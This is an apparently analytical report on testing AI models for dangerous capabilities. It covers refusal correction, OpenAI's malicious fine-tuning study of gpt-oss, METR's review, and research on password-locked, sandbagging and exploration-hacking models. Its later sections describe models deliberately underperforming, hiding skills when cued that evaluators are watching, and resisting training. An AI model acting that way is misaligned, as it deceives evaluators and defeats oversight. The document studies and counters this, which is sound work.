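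Refusals can be easy to miss. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents in cybersecurity, searched for typical phrases of apology or inability and for blocks by the provider's filter, and called its text search a heuristic. Such a search will miss a model that politely gives a useless answer. For its direct requests, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) had a second model read the full record of each run, because refusals took different forms and the same model did not always refuse consistently. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, says that another Claude model graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the company's dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. The sample mixed transcripts from the helpful-only model with others from partly trained and final versions, so a reader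 would need separate results for the helpful-only model to tell whether it complied.

Testers should then check the quality of the answers the model does give. In the FAR.AI study, fine-tuning left the 8-billion-parameter Llama's multiple-choice accuracy at 73%, but its rating for written answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 93% to 70%. The 405-billion-parameter model's rating fell only from 97% to 92%. A test that requires long written answers could therefore understate a small fine-tuned model's knowledge, even if the model never refuses. Specialists can help by reading a sample of the compliant answers and judging whether each is a serious attempt.

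Refusal ablation left the trivia ratings almost unchanged and so seems the cleaner method, but it may have faults that a trivia test would miss. Two commenters on the post by Khursheed and colleagues described informal experiments that point to such faults. One found that abliterated models kept most of their original behaviour but still sometimes refused. The other reported that ablation made a model more likely to repeat popular falsehoods, although measurements of its internal activity suggested that it still represented the correct answer.

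The remaining check is whether the helpful-only model matches the released model in general ability. Testers can give both models the same harmless tasks in the relevant field, which neither has a reason to refuse. If the helpful-only model does worse, either the training damaged it or it comes from too early a snapshot, and its score on the dangerous task is probably too low. The testers should then make a better version or allow for the loss in *U*, the margin for under-elicitation.

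### Correcting for the refusals that remain

Suppose the helpful-only model in the earlier example, which scored 45%, was still refusing 15% of the questions. On a test of 200 questions, it refused 30 and answered 170, getting 90 right. The testers marked every refusal as wrong, so its score was 90/200, or 45%.

The usual correction leaves the refused questions out:

**corrected score = raw score / (1 − refusal rate)**

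This gives 0.45/0.85, or about 53%, the same as 90 correct answers out of 170. The refusals had lowered the score by 8 points.

The correction assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered. It might have done better or worse. A model is likely to refuse the most openly dangerous questions, which may be harder than the rest or just more bluntly worded. The score would be 45% if the model got none of the refused questions right, 49.5% if it got 30% of them right, and 60% if it got them all right. METR's rule of counting an unfixed refusal as a success gives 60%, which a cautious tester can report as an upper limit, along with the corrected 53% and the refusal rate.

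Published studies score refusals differently. *BioSecBench-Refusal* excludes refused runs from its pass rate, as the correction does. *Beyond Success Rate* counts them as failures in its results on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and reports the refusal rate separately. In the example, the same model would score 53% under the first convention and 45% under the second. Readers cannot compare two scores without knowing which convention each one follows.

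The correction also changes how to interpret the gain from fine-tuning in the example. The model's score rose 15 points, from 45% to 60%, after training on the dangerous task. If the training also ended the remaining refusals, about 8 of those points may have come from compliance and only 7 from new skill.

Refusals affect results more on long tasks. If a task has ten steps and the model has an independent 15% chance of refusing at each, it will complete all ten without a refusal in only about 20% of runs. The formula would then divide by 0.20, and the result would depend on the few runs that the model completed. It's better to fix the refusals and run the test again. Asking again may be enough if refusals vary between attempts, but a model that refuses the same questions every time needs different prompts or more training.

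### What compliance cannot show

Even a helpful-only model that passes every check has been trained only to comply, not to do the dangerous task. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 only as an upper estimate of what someone could get by jailbreaking the model or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

A model may know the relevant facts but have had little practice at finding errors in a laboratory protocol or working through a long computer break-in. Removing its refusals does not give it that practice.

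Removing refusals also does not restore knowledge that the developer kept out of training. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, and an attacker might try to put that material back. To measure the effect of the reduction, Wallace and colleagues gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, which had not had the same data reduction, and compared the two models. Both did about equally well on biology, so the reduction had probably had little effect on gpt-oss's performance.

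Training on the dangerous task made more difference than removing refusals. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss both to stop refusing and to do biology tasks, its scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. They attributed only part of the rise to the loss of refusals.

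## Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, along with a study of how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues, who wrote the study, objected that a refusal rate describes only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. They therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b themselves, which they called malicious fine-tuning (MFT), and tested the resulting model.

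Malicious fine-tuning (MFT) combines training that removes refusals with training that makes the model better in a dangerous field. OpenAI did this to gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement, the other risk its framework tracks, because it judged the model far from the High threshold there and had already trained it on many software and research tasks.

### How OpenAI trained and tested the models

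OpenAI started from a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b and continued the reinforcement learning, using the same internal system it uses to train its own reasoning models. It also briefly tried training the model to imitate good answers, but only for cybersecurity.

For biology, the model practised on questions in the field while it had a web browser, so that it learned to mix reasoning, searching and reading. OpenAI chose this design because browsing had substantially raised its earlier models' scores on biology tests. It then measured the result on four tests of its own:

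- **Tacit knowledge** has multiple-choice questions about things that people usually learn at the laboratory bench or from colleagues.
- **Long-form biorisk** asks for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, which another model grades against experts' marking guides.
- **ProtocolQA** takes 108 questions about published laboratory procedures, each with a serious error added, and asks how to fix the procedure.
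- **TroubleshootingBench** does much the same with 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI gave the model a command line on an isolated machine, with common hacking tools and a browser. It trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These were mostly at high-school and college level, and OpenAI kept professional-level challenges for the final test. It also tested the model on five "cyber ranges", small emulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together.

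A model with a browser can look up the answers, so OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions to the challenges. On the biology tests, it also used a classifier to flag suspicious browsing and had people review the flagged cases.

### The budget

Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect data on harmful subjects, and a large compute budget (for example, seven figures in US dollars). They assume this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They do not state what OpenAI spent on MFT in compute, staff time or data collection, so a reader can't tell whether the test matched the attacker's budget.

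According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At $2 an hour, the price used earlier for Anthropic's 1% rule, that comes to $4.2 million. Anthropic's old rule would have covered 1% of this, or $42,000. The seven-figure budget OpenAI assumes for an attacker is at least $1 million, which is about 24% of the training cost and 24 times what Anthropic's rule would have covered.

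An attacker with $5 million could even pay for the chips to repeat the whole final training run, but would lack the expertise, the data and the money for the earlier experiments. So the assumption that nobody with that budget could build a comparable model depends mostly on attackers lacking expertise, and it gets weaker as training methods spread.

### What each step added in biology

Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss at several stages, so their results show roughly where the gains came from. All figures are percentages. The gpt-oss rows are cumulative, so the last gpt-oss row is the full MFT model.

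| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form biorisk | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| with refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| and browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| and extra biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
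| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |

Subtracting each gpt-oss row from the next gives the contribution of each step, in percentage points.

| Step | Tacit knowledge | Long-form biorisk | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | −1.0 | +62.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |
| Browsing | +8.4 | +4.4 | +3.1 | +0.9 |
| Extra biology training | +0.3 | +4.6 | +2.6 | +1.1 |
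| Total | +7.7 | +71.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

Most of the total comes from the long-form questions, on which the model scored 62.5% once it stopped refusing. That is about three times the rough expert baseline of 20%, and it took no extra biology training. On the other tests there were few refusals to remove. The 4-point fall on ProtocolQA is about four questions and may be due to chance or a slight side effect of the training.

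Browsing helped most with tacit knowledge, perhaps because some of that knowledge is written down somewhere if one knows where to look. The gain from browsing is hard to measure precisely because the released gpt-oss could already use a browser and MFT gave it more practice, so part of the gain may come from training rather than the tool. The split between the gains from browsing and from biology training might also have been different if OpenAI had added the biology training first.

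The biology training itself added 0.3 to 4.6 points, compared with 15 for task-specific fine-tuning in the invented example at the start of this report. Wallace and colleagues had not expected a dramatic change, because gpt-oss had been through extensive reinforcement learning before its release. OpenAI also had many copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, but this did not raise the measured scores.

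SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks from new technology, ran a further set of tests with OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues give these scores for three of the four:

| Model | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-class biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss with refusals removed | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| and browsing | 54.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| and extra biology training | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
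| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, browsing | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 |

To estimate how well the open model DeepSeek R1 would do with a browser, OpenAI tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product that apparently runs on R1. Browsing again helped gpt-oss on these tests, but the extra biology training did not, changing the scores by −0.6, +0.3 and −1.7 points. The training may have taught the model to do well on questions resembling OpenAI's own tests more than it taught biology in general. The differences are also small enough to be due to chance. There is therefore little evidence that MFT made gpt-oss better at biology, rather than more willing and better at searching.

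### Why cyber training added little

MFT improved cybersecurity performance even less. On the professional challenges, the trained model outscored the original by less than the margin of error and scored three points below o3. Without help, all the models scored zero on the five cyber ranges, though OpenAI expected a cybersecurity professional to solve all of them. (Wallace and colleagues imply that some models succeeded with hints, but OpenAI's model card reports that none did.) A small improvement from training could go undetected when scores are zero both before and after, but the zeros suggest that the models lacked something essential.

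The steps that had helped in biology could do little for the cyber tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks. It had a browser, but even after training it did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The model usually failed because it used its time poorly, mishandled tools, or gave up too soon on a promising approach. These weaknesses affect any long task, and training on a few hundred hacking puzzles did not fix them.

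OpenAI also tried several alternatives to reinforcement learning. It trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and it had gpt-oss propose several next steps and pick the best. None of these added more than four points.

An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much that would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts:

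**share solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)**

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If *α* is 1, every attempt is independent. In a hypothetical example, a model with a 5% chance per attempt would need about 27 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them if *α* is 1, and about 730 if *α* is 0.5. From the curve fitted to the real results, OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

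How reassuring that is depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that someone using their own computers to search open-source code for flaws can make hundreds of attempts unnoticed. An attack on a live system would probably set off alarms long before that many attempts.

These cyber results date from August 2025, when OpenAI judged that all the models it had evaluated were well below the High level in cybersecurity. By September 2026 it had placed Astra at the Critical level. A base model that uses its time and tools well might gain much more from the same training than gpt-oss did.

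### From the scores to the release

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that the model did not reach High capability even after malicious fine-tuning. On the second question, OpenAI reported that on most tests, at least one existing open model already came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

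Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". They say instead in the abstract of the 2026 ICLR conference version that the results led them to believe the net new harm was limited. OpenAI describes the release decision as a holistic judgement that also considers threat models and safeguards, so it is hard to say what score would have stopped the release.

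### What the comparison with o3 establishes

The argument that gpt-oss is below High, even if an attacker fine-tunes it, relies on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had placed o3 below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored below o3.

OpenAI's own biology tests largely support the claim that the fine-tuned gpt-oss is less capable than o3. o3 led by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench, the two tests that require the model to find out what went wrong in an experiment. On tacit knowledge, the paper's text puts gpt-oss one point ahead, but its chart puts o3 ahead by 1.2 points, and the model card also ranks o3 first. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 on SecureBio's human pathogen and molecular biology tests, by 4.6 and 1.3 points, though Wallace and colleagues describe the two models as similar on average across SecureBio's tests. "Below o3" therefore describes average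 performance, which may matter very little to an attacker who needs help with one particular step.

The other premise is that o3 was below High by a useful margin. METR calls o3 "close to OpenAI's High threshold". By the time gpt-oss was released, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT agent, a newer product, as High in biology. OpenAI's threshold was therefore not far above o3, and a model slightly weaker than o3 could also be only slightly below it. Comparing gpt-oss with ChatGPT agent on the same tests would have shown more clearly how far gpt-oss was from the threshold.

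How far the fine-tuned gpt-oss falls short of human experts on ProtocolQA depends on the baseline. The model scored 28.2%. OpenAI reports a median expert score of 42% and a higher baseline of 54%, which it calls the consensus score in the model card and the 80th percentile in the paper.

| If the threshold were | Room left for gpt-oss after MFT | Room left for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 13.8 points | 2.8 points |
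| 54% | 25.8 points | 14.8 points |

Both margins are comfortable for gpt-oss, at least on this test. In the inequality from the first section, they leave 14 to 26 points to cover whatever OpenAI's elicitation missed and whatever people invent later. On the tacit knowledge test, however, gpt-oss had already passed the 80th-percentile expert (63%) before any fine-tuning, and afterward it was only 4.3 points below the experts' consensus answer (80%).

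A model exactly as capable as o3 would be more dangerous if its weights were published, because OpenAI can't control downloaded copies. This doesn't affect whether gpt-oss crossed High, which is a threshold of capability, but it does mean a developer can't assume that an open-weight model is no riskier than one it already sells just because it is no more capable.

The comparison also assumes that MFT found roughly the worst version of gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues list reasons why it may not have. Their training sets were small and had gaps, with nothing in the cyber set on previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were basic, and other researchers have got better results by dividing a task among several agents. Reinforcement learning mainly improves how a model uses what it has already learned, so an attacker who trained gpt-oss on a large amount of new text, including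 material OpenAI had filtered out, might produce a more dangerous model.

### What the comparison with other open models establishes

Publishing a model adds little danger if attackers can already download an equally good one. The danger that a release adds is called its marginal risk, and OpenAI gave this consideration more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it a browser, but did neither for DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3, although it used jailbreak prompts to get past their refusals on the long-form test. The comparison therefore understates what an attacker could do with those three models. This bias is cautious because it exaggerates how far gpt-oss moves the frontier. If a rival without fine-tuning matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss, as Qwen3 did on the long-form questions, there is a strong case that releasing gpt-oss adds nothing there.

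It is weaker for laboratory troubleshooting. The fine-tuned gpt-oss led the best rival by 4.4 points on ProtocolQA and 7.3 on TroubleshootingBench. On the latter, even the released version was significantly better than all three rivals. OpenAI's statement that another open model came close on most tests is accurate, but the exception is one of the skills on which models still fell short of experts. A lead there matters more than a lead on a test that every model has already passed.

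The answer also depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. It first compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the study, and after adding them, OpenAI found that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the frontier. With the same scores, gpt-oss would have looked like more of an advance a few weeks earlier.

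Used alone, this test would allow models to reach any level of danger through a series of small increases. The released gpt-oss scored 4.6 points above the best rival on TroubleshootingBench. If three more developers each improved on the last by the same amount, the best open model would reach 36.8%, just above the expert baseline of 36.4%, and each developer could truthfully call its own step small. Wallace and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. For gpt-oss, that assessment depends on a comparison with o3 and on a threshold that OpenAI has not published.

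Models with equal scores may also differ in how practical they are to use. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip, so an attacker could run and retrain it much more easily than an equally capable model that needs a cluster.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method before it finished the study, but they did not repeat the fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that such large experiments need infrastructure and expertise that are rare outside major AI developers, so it was more productive for outsiders to check the company's methods. If that is right, few attackers could do what OpenAI did, which makes the test more cautious, but few outsiders could repeat it to check the results. SecureBio did test the finished biology model and found it less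 reliable and less thorough than o3 overall.

METR saw an early draft, a description of the training data, and records of tests on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model on which the company had first tried MFT. METR made 17 recommendations: 7 on elicitation, 6 on additional tests, 1 on mitigation and 3 requests for information. It marked 6 of them as highly urgent.

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did | Effect on the results |
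|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA is sound | Fixed the test and reran every model | Earlier scores had been too high |
| Train on tasks more like ProtocolQA | Added such tasks | The whole biology-training step added 2.6 points, and the model stayed well below experts |
| Show how scores change with more computing at test time | Published plots | More attempts at a biology question did not help |
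| State what the attacker can spend and do | Described the attacker in the paper | None on scores |
| Separate refusals from failures | Reported the model with only its refusals removed | Showed that refusals explained the zero on long-form questions |
| Publish clear criteria for High | Explained in part why it uses ProtocolQA | None, and the criteria remain unpublished |

METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. Of the full 17, it counts 8 as implemented, including 5 of the 7 on elicitation but only 2 of the 6 on additional tests. METR says OpenAI counted 9 as implemented.

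ProtocolQA drew so much attention because, as METR noted, it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. It therefore looked like the test that decided whether a model counted as High. An inflated score could have led OpenAI to classify a model as High by mistake, and training that neglected the skill being tested could have kept a model below the threshold when it belonged above it. Both of METR's recommendations about the test were aimed at those errors. OpenAI was also advised to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but refused on the grounds that no other test gave the same signal. It also added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 again fell short of the experts, so the judgement no longer depends on a single test.

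The three reviewers made 22 recommendations between them, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined three that the reviewers had called urgent. Since METR reports progress on all six of its own, these three seem to have come from the others. Apart from dropping ProtocolQA, they were:

- **Better scaffolding on every test.** A reviewer wanted the model to produce several answers each time and keep the best. OpenAI had tried something similar on part of the cyber work and expected little from doing it everywhere. That may be right, but it is a forecast where a measurement was possible, and Wallace and colleagues themselves name simple scaffolding as a limitation.
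- **A combined score for open and closed models.** An attacker could put most questions to a stronger closed model and use gpt-oss only for the ones it refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models hardly ever refuse its mostly harmless test questions, so the exercise would reveal little. This is a good reason not to use those tests for the purpose. It does not make the route any less available to an attacker.

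Readers cannot see how much the outside advice changed the final scores, because OpenAI has not published the drafts. METR's post originally mentioned a difference between what the draft and the published paper said about thresholds. OpenAI, which had the right to review the post before publication, asked METR to remove the reference because it considers drafts confidential. METR says it did not change its conclusions.

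The thresholds were the main thing METR could not check. When METR asked again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology, meaning it had set them before seeing the results. OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to raise the scores, but not whether the scores were low enough.

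METR's role was also limited in other ways. OpenAI asked only for suggestions that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, or what could happen if somebody had more resources than the imagined attacker. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and publishes the result.

Cryptography might one day allow a stronger check. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) discusses zero-knowledge proofs, which a developer could use to show that a particular private model had achieved a stated score without revealing its weights. For gpt-oss, such a proof would have confirmed the 28.2% score on ProtocolQA, but reviewers like METR would still have had to judge whether better training could have produced 35%.

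### Later open-weight releases

Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would use MFT as a guide, but it is unclear how many have. In September 2026, more than a year after the gpt-oss release, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still only recommended that developers test a model's performance after adversarial fine-tuning before releasing it, which gives little information about current practice.

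OpenAI later adapted gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open models that sort content according to a policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *gpt oss safeguard technical report* describes tests of how these models behave in ordinary chat, a use OpenAI advises against but can't prevent. Like the refusal rates for Gemma and Llama 3, these tests cover only the models as released.

A developer could reasonably argue against repeating the full study on a model of this kind, because anyone who wanted to fine-tune it for harm could start instead from the original gpt-oss, which was already public and which OpenAI had already tested. This argument assumes that the adaptation added no dangerous skill, which the developer could check with little effort by running the biology and cyber tests on both models with their refusals removed. The argument would not apply to a new and stronger base model, because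 the gpt-oss scores provide almost no evidence about what that model can do.

Another developer would have to change parts of the study to repeat it. OpenAI could compare its model with o3, whose capabilities it had already assessed, but a company without a closed model would need another baseline, such as human experts or a published threshold. It would also have to choose new open models for comparison. If it left those models without fine-tuning, as OpenAI did, its own model would look like a bigger advance than it was. A smaller developer might adapt the method by only removing refusals and adding a browser. For gpt-oss, this would have come within five points of the full MFT result on each of OpenAI's biology tests. But OpenAI learned this only by doing the rest of the training, and the next model may respond differently.

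## Checking whether fine-tuning brought out the full capability

OpenAI's biology training raised gpt-oss's scores by less than five points. The model may have been close to its limit, or OpenAI may have used the wrong kind of training, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give such answers. A prompt that supplies the skill, such as a French–English dictionary in a translation test, doesn't count. To show that a model lacks a capability, a tester would have to rule out prompts that nobody has thought of yet. Fine-tuning reduces the dependence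 on finding the right prompt, but there are many ways to fine-tune a model.

Testers can instead check their elicitation method on a model whose limit they know. They train a model to hide a skill it has, then measure how much of the skill the method recovers. If the method fails this check, it deserves little trust on a model whose limit is unknown. Passing justifies more trust, but how much depends on how closely the artificial case resembles a real one.

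### Password-locked models

A password-locked model performs at its best only when the prompt contains a particular password, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion weights, mostly to imitate a model with 1 billion. The tasks were programming, maths, explaining the bug in a piece of code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then fine-tuned each locked model without using the password and compared its score with the score it got when given the password.

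On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred demonstrations. A full solution gives the model more to learn from than a letter does and is harder to memorize.

Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations did not fully recover the hidden capability. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own hidden level, however many answers they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which weakened the conclusions Anthropic could draw.

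On the fault-finding task, fine-tuning on the reference answers left a large gap, even though they were good demonstrations. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers instead used answers from the strong model that the locked model had learned to match when given the password. So the locked model had the skill, but training it to imitate the reference answers did not bring it out.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where testers can recognize a good answer but can't write one. In one version, they repeatedly had the model generate answers and trained it on the best of them. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and fault-finding. It did worse on maths, where the locked model was imitating such weak answers that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. The largest runs generated 32,000 answers. In a run of that size, a model would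 produce about 1,600 correct answers if it were right 5% of the time, but only about three if it were right once in 10,000 attempts.

### The auditing game

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of unlocking such models. It tested worked examples in the prompt, training the model not to refuse, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate demonstrations. The methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective, according to a summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

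The UK AI Security Institute made the problem harder by not telling the testers which models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models for a blue team to examine. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama-3.3 that imitated an 8-billion-weight Llama unless they received a password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three were not sandbagging, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

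The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one model in five correctly. It wrongly judged that Cedar was not sandbagging, and was at least 90% confident that each of the honest models was. One of the honest models was a copy of the small Llama with extra layers that did nothing.

The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. For each task, it fine-tuned them on a single correct transcript from a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose above those it got with its password, and the team identified it as a sandbagger. The team ran out of time to train on the hacking challenges, so it failed to identify Oak as a sandbagger too. When the researchers did that training after the game, one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

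Training the models not to refuse requests did not recover any of either sandbagger's hidden performance, and it lowered most scores. Earlier studies, including Hofstätter and colleagues', had found that such training could recover hidden performance. Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the test. The result means a helpful-only model can comply with every request and still hide what it can do.

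The honest models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the blue team remained suspicious of it. Some of that gain may have been luck, because the team trained for many rounds and kept the version that improved most on the test. Even after training the models, the team classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus on removing possible sandbagging by training on the task, since detecting it is harder. Developers can use the higher score to assess capability without knowing why the earlier score was low.

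### Models that resist reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. A model could therefore prevent the training from working by avoiding good answers, a strategy researchers call exploration hacking. Jang and colleagues trained open models to do this on programming and biology tasks to find out whether testers would notice and what would undo it.

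One programming model normally passed about 65% of test cases, but only about 20% when a cue suggested that a safety team was testing it. Reinforcement learning barely changed the lower figure, although a version that had been trained less to underperform did recover. The biology model got worse with more reinforcement learning when the evaluation cue was present. The same training improved it when there was no cue, so the training set-up was working.

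Supervised fine-tuning quickly reversed the underperformance. The programming model recovered after about 100 training steps on good solutions from a smaller model. The biology model's accuracy rose from 80% to 98% after 10 steps. A tester who used only reinforcement learning could have wrongly concluded that the models lacked these skills.

These results also qualify the earlier finding about weak demonstrations. The smaller model's solutions were enough here because Jang and colleagues kept only the good ones, while the Llama 7B answers in the 2024 study included its mistakes. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes another study from the same year that started with a weak model's annotated work, then used reinforcement learning with the weak model as the judge. This recovered almost all the hidden performance. Combining the methods makes sense because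 the demonstrations get the model to attempt the task properly, and reinforcement learning can then improve its answers beyond the quality of the demonstrations.

### How closely hidden skills resemble natural ones

Researchers had trained all of these models to underperform, usually in a short round of fine-tuning at the end. Underperformance trained in this way may be unusually easy to remove. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data erases most behaviours implanted this way.

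Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether a password lock is harder to remove when a model learns it from the beginning of training rather than only at the end. They used very small models that learned to apply chains of simple functions to numbers. The models locked from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but a small number of demonstrations was still enough.

The hidden skill may also be easier to bring out than a natural one would be. Most of the locked models had learned from a version that had received extra training on the task, and the weak models they imitated had learned from that version's answers. A real model might have no such practice, and might never produce a good answer for reinforcement learning to reward. A model that underperforms in pursuit of a goal could also adapt to the testers' methods. On the other hand, it could be easier to catch than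 Cedar, since it might have to reason in writing about when to fail.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* provides some evidence from ordinary models. It reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands could close 95% of it. Changes that small can't store much new knowledge, so the models probably had most of the ability already. But the study measured success against full fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether a better method would bring out more capability.

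Testing on more varied examples would help. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studies five kinds of underperforming model, including one that follows an instruction to answer wrongly and one that learned to underperform through reinforcement learning. Its method works on the model's internal activity and needs only about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagged examples. But a tester who suspects a new model of sandbagging may not know of any setting where it is honest, and so may be unable to collect the honest examples.

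### Clymer's argument for task-specific fine-tuning

Experiments on locked models can't cover every real case, so a developer also needs a reason to expect the method to work on its own model. In the essay for Redwood Research, Clymer sets out what the developer has to establish:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal punishes underperformance, so the model gets a worse score in training when it holds back.
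3. Where the signal punishes underperformance, training removes it, and the improvement carries over to the test.

If all of this holds, the score after training should be close to what the model can do. Clymer accepts that the model may still underperform slightly, as long as the developer leaves a margin for it.

The model might hold back on only one or two important tasks, and these might not be in the training set. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who randomly puts five in the training set and five in the test set. If the model holds back on only one task, there is a 50% chance that the task is in the test set and the model is never trained on it. If the model holds back on two, the chance that both are in the test set is 22%, and for three it is 8%. A random split therefore protects much better against widespread underperformance than against a single hidden skill.

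**A test set unlike the training set.** Training a model on different tasks from those in the test keeps it from just learning the test, but may also fail to bring out the capability being tested. Training Oak on a reasoning task raised its score on that task by 7 points but left its score on the hacking challenges unchanged. Cedar, which underperformed broadly, gained 17 points on the same challenges after training on science questions. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password, but Oak's results show that testers can't rely on this.

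A subtler difference between the training and test sets is that in supervised fine-tuning the model predicts the next word of somebody else's answer, while in the test it continues its own. A model that can tell the two apart could imitate well in training and hold back in the test. Clymer relays a suggestion from Fabien Roger, one of the researchers behind password-locked models, that developers irregularly mix human and model text within each demonstration so the model can't predict which is coming.

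**Demonstrations weaker than the model.** If the model could do better than the best human answer, training it to match that answer rewards underperformance. Clymer thinks people can put off this problem by working longer, for example spending a week on an answer the model gives in five minutes. But a model may also do best with a strategy no person would use. In RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training them to work more like the experts could have made them worse. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem if the graders can recognize a good answer, but the model still has to try the better strategy at some point.

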